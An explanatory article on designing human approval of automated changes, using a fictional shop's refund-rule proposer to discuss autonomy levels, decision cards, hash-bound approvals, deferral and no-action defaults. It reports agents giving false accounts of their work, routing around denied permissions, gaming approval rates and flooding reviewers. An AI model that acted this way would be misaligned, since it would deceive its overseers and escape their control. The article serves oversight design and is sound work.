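# Human approval of automated changes: decision cards, no action by default, and autonomy levels

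## What it means for a person to approve an automated change

In human approval of automated changes, a computer system works out a change to software, settings, rules or its own instructions, and a person decides whether the change takes effect. Engineers have studied similar arrangements since the 1970s, mainly in remotely operated vehicles, aircraft cockpits and air traffic control. Much of the trouble arises because people tend not to consider what holds a change back while the person decides, or what happens if the person never answers.

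In this fictional example, an online shop runs a refund assistant, a program that handles refund requests under written rules. It pays claims of up to $50 automatically and sends larger ones to staff. A second program reviews past cases and proposes 20 rule changes a week. One in 20 would do harm if it went live, which is about one a week, or 52 of the 1,040 proposed in a year, and the harmful ones look like the rest. This week, a manager must decide whether to approve a proposal to raise the automatic limit from $50 to $200 for repeat customers. The change may be sensible, since staff might already be approving those claims. It may also mean that people who have learned to place two small orders first could get $200 without staff review.

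A *proposed change* is an exact, recorded alteration that an automated system has suggested but not yet made. *Promotion* means moving a proposed change into live use. "Raise the limit for repeat customers" is not exact enough to be a proposed change, because it doesn't say whether a repeat customer is someone with two orders in a lifetime or two in a year, or whether the $200 limit applies to each order or each month. A manager could approve one reading and get the other. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes a similar mistake on an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992. The crew meant to program a 3.0-degree glide path but did not realize that the autopilot was in a different mode, in which their entry set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute.

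### The gate has to stand outside the proposer

An *approval gate* is a mechanism outside the proposing system that stops a change until a permitted person approves it. Suppose the shop instead gives its proposing program full write access to the live rules and instructs it to ask the manager before changing anything. On most days this will look the same as a gate, but it works only if the program follows the instruction. The program may treat an edit as a typo correction and so not as a change. A long session may push the instruction out of the text that the program works from. A customer's message among the past cases may contain words that the program takes as permission. None of these failures requires ill intent, and in each case the change is live before the manager hears of it.

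The proposing program can be kept from changing the live rules by limiting its credential (a key that a computer checks before it accepts a command). Its credential lets it only read cases and add entries to a list of proposals. A separate release program holds the credential for the live rules. Before it installs a change, it checks that a permitted person's approval is on record and that the approved text matches the text to be installed. If the proposing program misreads its instructions, it can add a strange proposal to the list but can't change the live rules. A shop that doesn't want to build a release program can have the proposing program write the proposal and the manager type the new limit into the rules by hand.

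Suppose the proposing program skips the instruction to ask once in every 1,000 proposals. At 1,040 proposals a year, the shop gets about one unapproved change a year. Suppose the release program also fails once in 1,000 attempts, independently of the proposing program. An unapproved change then happens only if both fail on the same proposal. The chance of that is one in a million per proposal, or roughly once in a thousand years.

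*The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a study of automation for controllers by an expert panel of the US National Research Council, makes the general point that a function is far more robust if it stops only when the main computer and its backup both fail than if any single failure can stop it. The panel also warned against trusting calculated reliability figures, partly because some failures would not occur to any analyst, such as when a construction worker with a backhoe cut the power to New York's radar control facility. In the refund case, the weak spot is the assumption that the failures are unrelated. That assumption is false if the proposing program can edit the release program or add itself to the list of permitted approvers, so it must be prevented from changing either of those too.

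Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, also separate choosing an action from carrying it out. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide automation into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. A designer can automate each to a different degree. The shop's proposing program acquires and analyses information without human help and selects a change to suggest, but implements nothing. The gate sits between selection and implementation. The model grew out of the study of human operators, so applying its distinction to write access and credentials is an inference, though a small one.

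### Ten levels of automation

A ten-level scale is the usual measure of how much a machine may do before a person has a say. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set it out in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles, and Parasuraman and colleagues restated it in 2000. The table shortens the wording of the National Research Council's copy. The last column applies each level to the refund limit, assuming the manager does nothing.

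| Level | What the computer does | Limit if the manager does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | $200 |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | $200 |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | $200 |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | $200 |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | $200, once the time runs out |
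| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the human approves | $50 |
| 4 | Suggests one course of action | $50 |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | $50 |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | $50 |
| 1 | Offers no help; the human decides and does everything | $50 |

The panel cautioned that the levels are qualitative and do not measure equal steps, and the step from level 5 to level 6 shows why. At both levels, the manager sees the proposal and can stop it. Suppose the program files the $200 proposal at 5 p.m. on Friday and the manager first looks at it on Monday morning. The limit is still $50 at level 5, but at level 6, with a 24-hour veto period, the shop has been paying claims of up to $200 since Saturday evening.

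In the level 5 arrangement, which human-factors researchers call *management by consent*, the automation needs the person's agreement before it takes a significant step. Level 6 is a form of *management by exception*, in which the automation takes the step unless the person objects. Airliners use both. Airbus designed the A320 to begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude only after the pilot enables it, which is management by consent. A flight management system that flies the whole stored route unless the crew changes it is an example of management by exception. For changes to a live system, the case for consent is stronger, mainly because a proposal that nobody reads then has no effect.

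Some online summaries of the scale confuse consent with a veto. They describe level 5 as a rule under which the computer acts if the human does not intervene, but that rule belongs at level 6. A shop that copied its policy from such a summary would think that changes needed the manager's consent, when in fact the computer would make them if the manager was away and did not respond.

The line between levels 4 and 5 is much less clear. The National Research Council panel noted that at levels 2 to 4, a person may carry out a suggestion by hand, as when a controller speaks an instruction to a pilot, or have the machine send it with a single input. A suggestion that takes effect at one keystroke is hard to distinguish from a level 5 approval. *Automation*, a chapter of the 2003 design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, includes a rule that automation should go no further than suggesting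 a preferred action for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. Read strictly, that rules out level 5 for risky changes. But the FAA took the rule from the panel's report, and on the panel's account a one-keystroke release can still count as level 4. The distinction matters less with a proper gate, because the proposing program can only suggest changes, so it always stays at level 4, while the proposer and the release program together work at level 5.

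The scale also covers only who acts and who hears about it, not the size of the action. Raising the refund limit to $55 and raising it to $5,000 are both level 5 if a manager approves them first. A workable grant of autonomy therefore has to specify the kind of change and a limit on its size, as well as a level.

### In, on and out of the loop

Policies and news reports mostly use a looser vocabulary. A person is *in the loop* when the action waits for their decision. They are *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in. They are *out of the loop* when the system acts and nobody is in a position to step in. The manager is in the loop at levels 1 to 5 and on the loop at level 6. Level 7 is arguable, since a manager who hears of every change immediately can still reverse it. By level 8 the manager hears of changes only on request, so "out of the loop" is the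 fair description.

Ivanov (2022), in the conceptual paper *Automated decision-making*, bases the human's role on the kind of decision. The human can be out of the loop for quick, standardised, frequent decisions with minor consequences, but needs to be in or on the loop for complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and significant ethical issues. By that test, the refund assistant can pay a $20 claim alone, while a change to the rule that sets its limit probably needs a person. In the conclusion, Ivanov does not choose between "in" and "on" for the harder cases, though that choice determines what happens to the $200 proposal over the weekend.

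Aviation researchers also use "out of the loop" to describe a person who formally has control but has lost track of what is going on. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study of a system that automatically loaded air traffic instructions into the flight computers. Pilots who used it knew less about the current state of their aircraft and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft climbed, they responded late or looked for the problem in the wrong place, such as the autopilot.

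A manager who is at work can end up in the same position. If they approve all 20 proposals in two minutes on a Monday, every change has waited for a human decision. The shop can truthfully claim a human in the loop, but the manager may still not know the current refund limit.

### A single command or a lasting change

The pilots in that simulator were dealing with single commands in the middle of a task. Much of the research on approval involves similar situations, so applying it to a program that rewrites rules takes some care.

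The manager might receive one request to pay a customer $180 and another to raise the limit to $200 for repeat customers. Wrongly approving the payment costs $180, but wrongly approving the new limit repeats the mistake in every claim it covers until someone notices. If 30 repeat customers a week claim an average of $120 each (again, illustrative figures), the business pays out $3,600 a week that staff used to check. If nobody notices for four weeks, that comes to $14,400. Most of those refunds may be legitimate, but restoring the old limit does not recover the money paid out on fraudulent ones.

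Mistakes in a rule change also take longer to show. A pilot who accepts a wrong altitude can watch the instruments move. Olson points out that a delay between an entry and its effect makes an error harder to catch. About the closest cockpit equivalent to a rule change is Olson's example of navigation data that a crew enters before taxiing and that may not affect the aircraft until many hours into the flight.

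Another of Olson's cases is an even closer match because it involves a side effect. In some flight computers, changing the landing runway deletes all the stored altitude restrictions for the approach. Pilots do not expect this, so they often do not check for it. A change to the refund rules could easily have a similar hidden effect. If the shop's fraud check runs only on claims that go to staff, raising the automatic limit to $200 also removes that check for claims between $50 and $200, and the proposal might not mention fraud.

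Managers have more time than pilots in a descent, however, which should make them better at this. People under time pressure use less of the available information and tend to stick to one strategy, according to research that Olson reviews. A crew on approach cannot put the decision off until tomorrow, but a manager nearly always can, and can also reread the text, test it on old cases and ask a colleague. On the other hand, managers get no quick sign of a mistake, and each mistake lasts longer. Flight simulator studies cannot show which of these effects is larger, so results from people who review code, settings or rules should count for more wherever they exist.

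## The decision card and its three answers: approve, reject, defer

Even with a week to decide, a manager can judge a proposal only by the information it contains. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents (programs that write code and run commands on a person's computer) misusing their access to files. In 31 of the reports, part of the cause was an approval prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files.

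In one example, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace the word "hello" in a file. Codex then asks for approval of a script that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and searches the file for the old and new words, although the only effect is one changed word. A short command can be just as hard to judge. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a user who approves it lets the computer run whatever code the script contains. People mostly post about agents after something has gone wrong, so the 31 reports show that such prompts contribute to harm, but not how common the prompts are.

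A *decision card* is a short record that gives the approver the exact change, the reason for it, the evidence, the risks, how to undo it, and the possible answers. Here is a card for the refund limit, with made-up figures.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact change | Rule 12 now reads: "Pay claims of up to $50 automatically." Add: "Also pay one claim per calendar month of up to $200 automatically for any customer with at least two orders delivered in the past 12 months." |
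| Reason (from the proposing program) | Staff approve nearly all of these claims, and customers wait two days for the answer. |
| Evidence (from the shop's test program, 9 October) | In the eight weeks to 4 October, 240 claims would have qualified. Staff approved 228 and refused 12. The new rule would have paid all 240, including $1,440 on the 12 that staff refused. |
| Who and what it affects | About 30 customers a week, with claims averaging $120. Staff save about three hours a week. The fraud check runs only on claims that go to staff, so these claims would skip it. |
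| Worst plausible outcome | A group opens 100 accounts, places two small orders on each and claims $200 per account. The shop loses $20,000 in a month. |
| Way back and its cost | The release program can restore the old rule in five minutes. Refunds already paid, about $3,600 a week, stay paid. |
| Expiry | Friday 16 October, 5 p.m. If nobody answers, the limit stays at $50. |
| Permitted approvers | The refunds manager and the head of fraud. Both must approve. |
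| Answers | Approve; reject, with a reason; defer, to a stated date. |

### What each field prevents

The exact change should come from a program that compares the proposed text with the live text, because a summary can leave things out. Suppose the proposing program also deleted a line about damaged goods while editing rule 12. "Raises the limit for repeat customers" would still be a true summary, but the comparison would show the deletion. Similarly, YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built, keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files and shows the user which files the agent has added, modified, deleted or renamed. Only the user can make the changes permanent.

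Stating the reason on the card helps the manager spot a change that works as written but solves the problem poorly. If the problem is that customers wait two days, the manager could instead ask staff to handle these claims first and keep the fraud check. Without the reason, the manager would not know to consider this alternative.

The evidence needs a date and the name of whoever produced it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that help run networks and cloud services, lists outdated evidence among the new kinds of failure that these agents bring. The survey also found that research supports agents fairly well in reading data and diagnosing faults, but much less completely in changing settings. A manager might therefore trust the proposing program's account of the delay more than its remedy.

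The manager can use the evidence on the card to work out the net cost of the change, which the reason leaves out. Over eight weeks, the new rule would have paid out $1,440 in claims that staff refused, or $180 a week. If staff time costs $25 an hour, the three hours saved each week are worth $75. On these figures the change loses $105 a week, so the manager has to decide whether faster refunds are worth that much. Rerunning the test would not show whether customers would claim differently once they knew that nobody checks, because the 240 customers in the test made their claims while staff were checking them.

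The next two fields, side effects and the worst plausible outcome, cover what a test on past cases tends to miss. A side effect such as the lost fraud check is not in the text of rule 12. The worst plausible outcome covers events that did not happen in the eight weeks of the test. It must be plausible because approvers will stop reading the field if every card mentions bankruptcy. A useful entry states who could cause the loss, how they would do it and how much it would cost.

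The file reports show why a decision card should state how much effort undoing a change would take, though people tend to ask only whether it can be undone. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered from the damage, 31% of cases were easy to undo, 29% took the user substantial effort and 40% were partly or wholly permanent. Some effects can't be undone, such as an agent passing a password to an attacker.

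An expiry date stops someone from approving a card in December based on claims from August and September. The list of permitted approvers stops the proposal from going to whoever answers fastest. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) describes a design for a separate approval service that works out who holds the relevant role when a request arrives. A card addressed to "the head of fraud" rather than to a named employee therefore still reaches the right person after a change of staff.

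### A bad card for the same change

The proposing program could instead have sent the manager this:

> Speed up refunds for loyal customers by updating the refund rules. Tests: passed. Risk: low. Reversible: yes. Approve / Not now

Every word on the card could be true and still mislead the person deciding. "Loyal customers" are people with two deliveries in a year, which includes anyone who places two $5 orders just to qualify. "Tests: passed" may mean only that the refund assistant can load the new rule file without an error. The risk may be rated low because the proposing program calculated it from the past eight weeks, when staff were still checking these claims. The change is "reversible" in that the shop can withdraw the rule, but it can't recover the $3,600 it pays out each week.

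This card doesn't show the number 200 or that the change affects the fraud check, so the head of fraud never hears about the change. "Not now" is also a problem because it has no date and requires no reason. The proposing program can send the card again every morning, and the manager may eventually press "Approve" to make it stop.

### Who writes the card

The bad card illustrates a serious objection to the whole arrangement. If the proposing program writes the card, it frames the decision in its own favour, even without deceiving anyone. Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks with hidden side effects and let them see what their commands had done to the files. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, the side effects looked to the agent like part of the job, so it would have no reason to list them as risks.

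Sometimes the agent's account is false. Among the incidents in which Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent had reacted, 68% of agents carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, 21% admitted the harm, and 11% gave a false account, such as made-up test results or a claim to have fixed bugs that were still there. These cases come from reports of things going wrong, so false accounts are presumably much less common among agents overall. But a manager who reads "tests passed" in the words of the agent that proposed the change can't tell from that whether it is true.

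It is best to have programs other than the one proposing a change produce the facts on the card. On the full card, the proposing program writes only the text of the new rule and the reason for it. A comparison program produces the difference between the old and new text, and a test program that the proposing program can't edit produces the test results. Bernstein's *Approval cards v2*, the documentation for a tool that asks people to approve agents' actions, describes a similar split. The agent states its intent in a field of limited length. Detectors look for dangerous operations such as deleting database records, and the steps for undoing an action come from a standard procedure for that class of tool.

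Cheng and Cheng's approval service can either fetch the facts from the company's own systems or accept them from the agent's request. Fetching them is safer. The request can also include the criteria for deciding whether a person needs to see the action. A shop should not let the agent set those criteria, since it could use them to avoid the manager's review.

Independent facts don't fully answer the objection. The proposing program still chooses which changes to suggest, and if it also chooses the test period, it may pick eight quiet weeks, so someone else should set the period in advance. Missing facts are harder to deal with, because comparing rule texts won't reveal that the fraud check depends on the $50 limit unless a person who knows the system has recorded that link. For the same reason, it makes sense to get the "worst plausible outcome" from someone with no stake in the change,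 such as a member of the fraud team, or from a second program instructed to argue against it.

### What approval prompts in current products show

Few products come close to the full card. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 widely used AI agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen use *runtime approval*, in which the agent pauses mid-task and asks a person to allow the next step. They sort the designs along six dimensions, which the table turns into questions. A *sandbox* is a closed-off part of a computer that limits what a program's commands can reach.

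| Question | What the products do | The refund card |
|---|---|---|
| What does the person approve? | Mostly single commands; sometimes a plan, a file change or a request for wider access | A change to a rule |
| How much does one answer cover? | One command, one use of a tool, a plan or a whole session | One exact text |
| What triggers the request? | Every action, a step outside the sandbox, a high risk estimate, a match with a dangerous pattern, a rule that the user set, or low confidence on the agent's part | Any change to the live rules |
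| Which answers can the person give? | Allow or deny, often with "always allow"; sometimes edit or comment | Approve, reject or defer |
| How does the design limit fatigue? | Remembered permissions, sandboxes, approval of whole plans, or a mode that skips approval | Refunds within the rules need no card |
| What does the person see? | Anything from a bare "Allow this action?" to the raw command, an explanation of the risk, or a full comparison of the old and new text | The comparison, plus tests, effects and way back |

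Wang and colleagues found the most informative displays where a person approves a file change or a plan. Most prompts, however, concern single commands, for which the person typically sees one line of raw text. A rule change resembles a file change, so the shop can use the more informative kind of display. Some products also show a summary first and the details on request. That would suit a manager who gets 20 cards a week, as long as the summary includes the side effects.

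The most common way to limit fatigue in these products is "always allow", but it works badly for rules because it approves requests that nobody has seen yet. A manager who chose it for changes to rule 12 would also have approved a later change from $200 to $5,000. Sandboxes are a better option for commands. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that sandboxes cut prompts by 84% in Claude Code, its coding agent. But a live refund rule has to act on real customers, so the shop can use a sandbox only to test a new rule.

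No set of answers in the survey includes deferral, probably because a coding agent stops work while it waits, so a prompt left open for two weeks is of little use. A proposal to change a refund rule, however, can wait without holding anything up, because the old rule stays in effect.

The survey relies on public documentation rather than user studies, so it shows what products display but not which displays lead people to better decisions.

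### What each answer does to the proposal

The simplest way to define the answers is by the state in which each one leaves the proposal.

| State | How the proposal gets there | Limit for repeat customers | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | The program files it, and the required approvers have not all answered | $50 | Approved, rejected, deferred, expired or superseded |
| Approved | Every required approver accepts this exact text | $50 | Promoted, expired or superseded |
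| Promoted | The release program puts it into live use | $200 | Rolled back |
| Rejected | A permitted approver refuses it | $50 | Nothing; a new attempt needs a new proposal |
| Deferred | An approver postpones it to a date, or until stated information arrives | $50 | Pending, expired or superseded |
| Expired | The deadline passes before promotion | $50 | Nothing |
| Superseded | Someone edits the proposal, or the live rules it depends on change | $50, unless another change has altered it | Nothing |
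| Rolled back | Someone restores the earlier rule | $50 | Nothing; a new attempt needs a new proposal |

The $200 limit applies in only one of the eight states. The table also separates "approved" from "promoted", which many people would treat as the same thing. For example, the shop might promote changes only on Tuesday mornings, when staff are there to watch the results. If the manager approves a proposal on Monday, either the proposal or the live rules could change before it is promoted.

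### Tying an approval to exact content

To close that gap, the release program has to check that the text is the same as what the manager approved. Programs usually do this with a *hash*, a short string calculated from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. SHA-256, the method Bernstein uses, produces 64 characters whether the input is one sentence or a whole book. If someone changes "$200" to "$2000" after the manager approves, the hash changes completely.

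Bernstein calculates the hash from the whole card, including the stated intent, the risks and how to undo the action. An approval must include that hash. If the hash doesn't match a card the system issued, or the approval arrives after the deadline, the system refuses the approval and logs the refusal. Nobody can later remove a warning that the action was irreversible and claim that the approver never saw it. This protects the approver after an accident and helps businesses that are legally required to keep records, although it doesn't prove that the approver read the card.

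A matching hash doesn't guarantee a matching effect. Suppose another rule sends all claims from accounts less than 30 days old to staff. The manager approves the $200 limit on Monday, and that evening a colleague removes the rule about new accounts. On Tuesday the approved text is the same to the letter, but it now lets someone open an account, place two orders and collect $200 within days. An approval therefore has to lapse if the live system changes first. The card should carry a second hash, taken from the live rules at the time of the test, and the release program should make these checks:

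1. Every required approver has approved, and the deadline has not passed.
2. The hash of the text it is about to install matches the one that they approved.
3. The hash of the live rules still matches the one on the card.

It also has to block other changes to the rules between the last check and the installation, or the same problem could occur in that gap. Bernstein's documentation lists no field for a hash of the live system. A short deadline reduces that risk, but a colleague could still change something within the hour.

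The third check is too strict if the hash covers every rule the shop has, because promoting one change then cancels all the other approvals. A manager who approved 20 proposals on Monday would see the first go live on Tuesday and the other 19 lapse. A more practical hash covers only the rules the change depends on, here the refund limits, the fraud check and the treatment of new accounts. Someone then has to keep that list of dependencies up to date. When an approval lapses, the test program can run again and show the manager only what differs from the card they already read.

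The hash must also cover the thing that takes effect, rather than a reference to it. The command `python3 setup.py` has the same hash even if someone rewrites the script. Similarly, a rule to pay "customers on the trusted list" keeps its hash while the list grows from 50 names to 5,000.

### Edited proposals and second approvers

The manager may like the idea but prefer a limit of $100. Some products let a person edit an action before approving it, and Wang and colleagues give the example of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. For a lasting rule, the edited text should count as a new proposal with its own hash and tests, and the original should be marked as superseded. Otherwise the record will pair a $100 rule with test results for a $200 rule. If the tests run in a minute, the manager can change the figure, check the new results and approve in one sitting.

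By editing the proposal, the manager has become the author of the $100 rule, and if their approval is enough, nobody else has reviewed it. That is a good reason to ask for a second approver. It also makes sense to ask for one when the worst plausible loss exceeds what one person may normally approve, when the change can't be fully reversed, or when it weakens a check that belongs to another team. The $200 proposal needs the head of fraud's approval for that last reason. Changes to the gate itself, including the list of permitted approvers, also call for a second approver.

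Sometimes the first reviewer lacks the experience to judge the change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes a rule that Amazon introduced after a series of outages. Junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's sign-off for every code change they make with AI help. Amazon already had code reviews, so the rule mainly changes who may approve.

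A second approver helps less than they would if the two people judged independently. If each misses four harmful changes in ten, independent judgment would let only 16 in 100 get past both. But they read the same card, so if it omits the fraud check, they will probably both miss the problem. The second person may also assume that the first has checked the details. The shop can reduce both effects by choosing people who know different things and by hiding each answer until both have decided.

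### What the proposing program should learn from a rejection

A rejection ends the proposal, but the program that made it still has the same goal. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, described this problem with agents in a June 2026 interview with The Register, a technology news site. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* recounts his example of an agent that has to upgrade a database and decides to delete and recreate it. If the agent learns only that it lacks permission to delete the database, it looks for another way to do the same thing. Brandwine said agents did much better when Amazon explained that the action would disrupt a live service. Clubic, a French technology site, adds that he recommends putting the constraint in the agent's initial instructions.

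This is one company's experience, and neither account gives figures. Brandwine was talking about agents that can act, whereas the refund program can only file proposals. It can't bypass the gate, but it can propose the same idea again in another form. If a $200 limit is rejected without a reason, the program might propose $199, or a $200 limit for "established accounts". It might also propose $30 increases, five of which would raise the limit from $50 to $200 if approved. The card should therefore show earlier rejections for the same rule and the total change over the past few months, as well as the latest step.

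So a rejection should come with a reason, and the wording of that reason affects what the program proposes next. If the reason is "The card doesn't mention the fraud check", the program may mention it next time and propose the same rule. "Don't take claims above $50 out of the fraud check" rules out both the $199 version and the gradual one, while still allowing a better idea, such as running the fraud check on automatic payments.

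Letting the program learn from its rejections is risky. If its developers reward it for getting proposals approved, it may learn which arguments the manager likes and which risks the manager overlooks. Its approval rate would then rise without the changes getting any better. It is safer to store the reasons for rejection as constraints on future proposals and to judge the program by how its promoted changes turn out. A new constraint changes the program's instructions, so if the program drafts one from the manager's comment, the draft needs its own card. The manager can avoid this extra step by writing the constraint directly.

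### Why a deferral needs a date and a limit

*Defer* is a recorded answer that postpones the decision to a stated date or until stated information arrives. The change is not promoted in the meantime. Deferring makes sense when the approver can name a fact that would settle the matter. For example, the head of fraud might be halfway through a report on accounts that place small orders before a large claim, and expect to finish by 26 October. Deferring the $200 proposal to that date makes more sense than guessing now. An approver who can't name such a fact is probably avoiding a rejection, and the deferral gives the proposing program no useful feedback.

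A deferral that waits for information also needs a date, because the information may never come. The head of fraud may leave or drop the report. Without dates, deferred proposals also pile up. If the manager defers five of the 20 proposals each week and never goes back to them, 260 will be waiting after a year. Many will refer to rules that no longer exist, and anyone who clears the backlog in an afternoon will hardly read each proposal.

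The evidence also goes out of date. Test results from August and September are a poor guide to the weeks after Christmas, when shops get many more returns. When a deferral ends, the test program should therefore run again, and the proposal should return to pending with a new card. A limit on the total delay, such as two deferrals or 30 days from filing, prevents a proposal from being deferred indefinitely. A proposal that reaches the limit expires, but the program can file it again with current figures if the idea is still good.

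The card can also show the effects of deferring. For the refund limit, these are three hours of staff time a week and a two-day wait for about 30 customers, which the shop can easily bear for a fortnight. If the proposal instead fixed a fault that was paying some customers twice, the shop would lose money on every day of the deferral, so the manager should see the daily loss next to the button.

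## Why no answer should mean no change

The manager will leave some cards unanswered, without even deferring them, so the shop needs a rule for those. The refund card follows *no action by default*, under which the release program never promotes a proposal that nobody has answered. Under the opposite rule, a *veto window*, a change takes effect unless someone objects in time, as at level 6 of the ten-level scale.

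The case for no action by default rests on four premises:

1. People leave proposals unanswered for many reasons besides agreement.
2. Promoting a bad change usually costs more than delaying a good one.
3. People know the present state better than the proposed one.
4. If silence promotes changes, a proposer gains by sending more than anyone can read.

Each premise fails in some situations, and a veto window can be the better rule there.

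### What silence can mean

The manager may be on leave, or the card may be in a spam folder. They may have read the card, failed to work out what the change would do and put it aside. With two approvers, each may think the other is dealing with it. Sometimes nobody has told the approver that a decision is waiting. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs a service called CodePipeline that moves new software through testing to release and can pause for a person's approval. AWS's *Add a manual approval action to a stage* describes notifying the approvers as an optional setting.

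This matters mainly because harmful proposals may well go unanswered more often than sound ones, even though they look like the rest. If both went unanswered equally often, 5% of the unanswered proposals would be harmful, the same share as among all proposals. But riskier changes, such as the $200 limit, need two approvers. If each approver independently leaves a fifth of their cards unanswered, 20% of cards that need one answer will stall, compared with 36% of those that need two. A change with a complicated side effect also takes longer to understand, which makes it easier to put off.

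Suppose half of the harmful proposals and a fifth of the sound ones get no answer. These rates, like the shop, are invented. In a year, 26 of the 52 harmful proposals and about 198 of the 988 sound ones would go unanswered. Harmful proposals would then make up 11.6% of the unanswered ones (26 of 224), more than twice their 5% share of the whole queue.

If harmful proposals tended to look alarming, however, the manager might answer them first and leave only one in ten unanswered. The harmful share among the unanswered proposals would then fall to 2.6%. The shop can find out which case applies by having someone review a sample of expired proposals every few months.

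### What a wrong change costs

The two rules differ only when a proposal gets no answer, in which case one promotes the change and the other does not. Let *B* be the benefit of promoting a good change, *H* the harm from promoting a bad one, and *p* the share of unanswered proposals that are bad. Promoting an unanswered proposal then has an average net benefit of (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H*, which is positive only if *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*).

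The table uses a benefit of $200 for each good change and three figures for the harm, all invented. The last column shows what the shop would gain or lose in a year by promoting all 224 unanswered proposals.

| Harm from one bad change | Promoting on silence pays if the harmful share is below | Result over a year at 11.6% |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2.0% | Loses about $220,000 |
| $1,520 | 11.6% | Breaks even |
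| $1,000 | 16.7% | Gains about $14,000 |

If a bad change costs $10,000, promoting a change when no one answers is a mistake even at the whole queue's 5% share of bad changes. If a bad change costs $1,000 because the shop can undo it cheaply, the veto window is the better choice, even though more than one in nine of the changes it lets through would do harm. Premise 2 is therefore true only of some changes.

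How soon someone notices a bad change often decides whether its losses pass the break-even point. A change that loses the shop $250 a week passes that point just after week six. It costs $1,000 if someone catches it after four weeks and $10,000 if it runs for 40. Any judgment that a change is cheap to undo therefore has to account for the time until somebody looks, and a shop too busy to answer proposals may also be too busy to check their results.

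The table can overstate the benefit of promoting on silence, because it treats a good change as lost forever if nobody answers in time, when often the manager is only late. If the $200 builds up evenly over a year and the manager approves the change two weeks late, the delay costs about $8. If a harmful change costs $1,000, promoting on silence then pays only if fewer than 0.8% of the unanswered proposals are harmful. A veto window works best for small changes that would otherwise never get an answer.

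### How well anyone knows the present state

The shop has run the $50 limit for months and knows roughly what it costs. It has tested the $200 limit only on old claims. If the manager does nothing, next week will probably look like last week, and that predictability is useful even if the old rule is mediocre.

The premise weakens as conditions change around a rule. A three-year-old limit may have the same wording but different effects, perhaps because prices have risen or fraudsters have learned to claim $49. The premise can also fail for a change that went live an hour ago, because people then know the previous state best, which is a reason to roll back. And sometimes the present state won't last whatever the manager does, as when a licence or a security certificate is about to expire.

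### Sending more than anyone can read

Suppose the manager can read 20 cards a week with care and the proposing program starts sending 100. Under a veto window, 80 changes a week go live unread, and if one in 20 is harmful, four of them do harm. If the default is no action, those 80 expire instead, and sending more cards mostly makes the manager less likely to read the program's best proposals.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. If the program's developers judge it by how many of its changes go live, a version that files more proposals or splits one change into ten will score better.

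There is little evidence that people exploit silence in this way. From 1938 to 1962, a company in the United States could sell a new drug 60 days after filing an application unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. FDA's *Part III*, a chapter of the agency's history, reports over 6,000 applications in the first nine years and 13,000 by 1962. But the law had only just begun to require applications, so these numbers don't show that companies were counting on tired reviewers. People who file too much also lose their reviewers' goodwill. A program can produce an extra proposal with almost no effort and has no goodwill to lose, so the worry is more serious for programs.

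A cap of 20 proposals a week would remove most of the problem, and the fourth premise would then be a weak argument against a veto window. No action by default doesn't completely solve the problem either, because a manager with 100 cards waiting may approve them all just to clear the list.

### Fail-safe defaults

Security engineers have long applied a similar rule to access. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder list eight principles for designing protection. One is *fail-safe defaults*, which means that a system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to permit it. They credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

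They give two reasons for refusing access by default. First, designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some of the things they need to protect, and refusing access to those is safer. Second, faults are easier to notice. When access requires explicit permission, a fault tends to keep out people who should get in, and they soon report it. If the system instead allows access unless there is a specific reason to refuse, a fault tends to let people in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

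The principle concerns access to stored information, and installing a rule requires such access because the release program has to write to the live rules. Suppose a mail fault stops the manager from receiving any cards for a month. With no action by default, the shop misses about 80 changes. A veto window would let those changes go live, including four harmful ones, without anyone outside the proposing program knowing about them.

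The second reason applies less well here. A person who can't open a file complains within minutes, but customers don't complain about a rule change that never happened. The mail fault could last for months under either rule. The shop should therefore count expired proposals and alert someone when the number rises sharply.

Saltzer and Schroeder also warn that their principles are not absolute rules. A design that departs from one needs a careful review to confirm that the departure is harmless or that the designer has allowed for it. It is reasonable to hold a veto window to the same standard.

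Software release systems commonly treat no answer as a reason not to proceed. If nobody answers an approval request in CodePipeline within seven days, AWS marks it as failed and the release does not continue. GitHub stops a release after 30 days without an answer, according to *Reviewing deployments*, its instructions for a version of its code-hosting software that it discontinued in September 2023.

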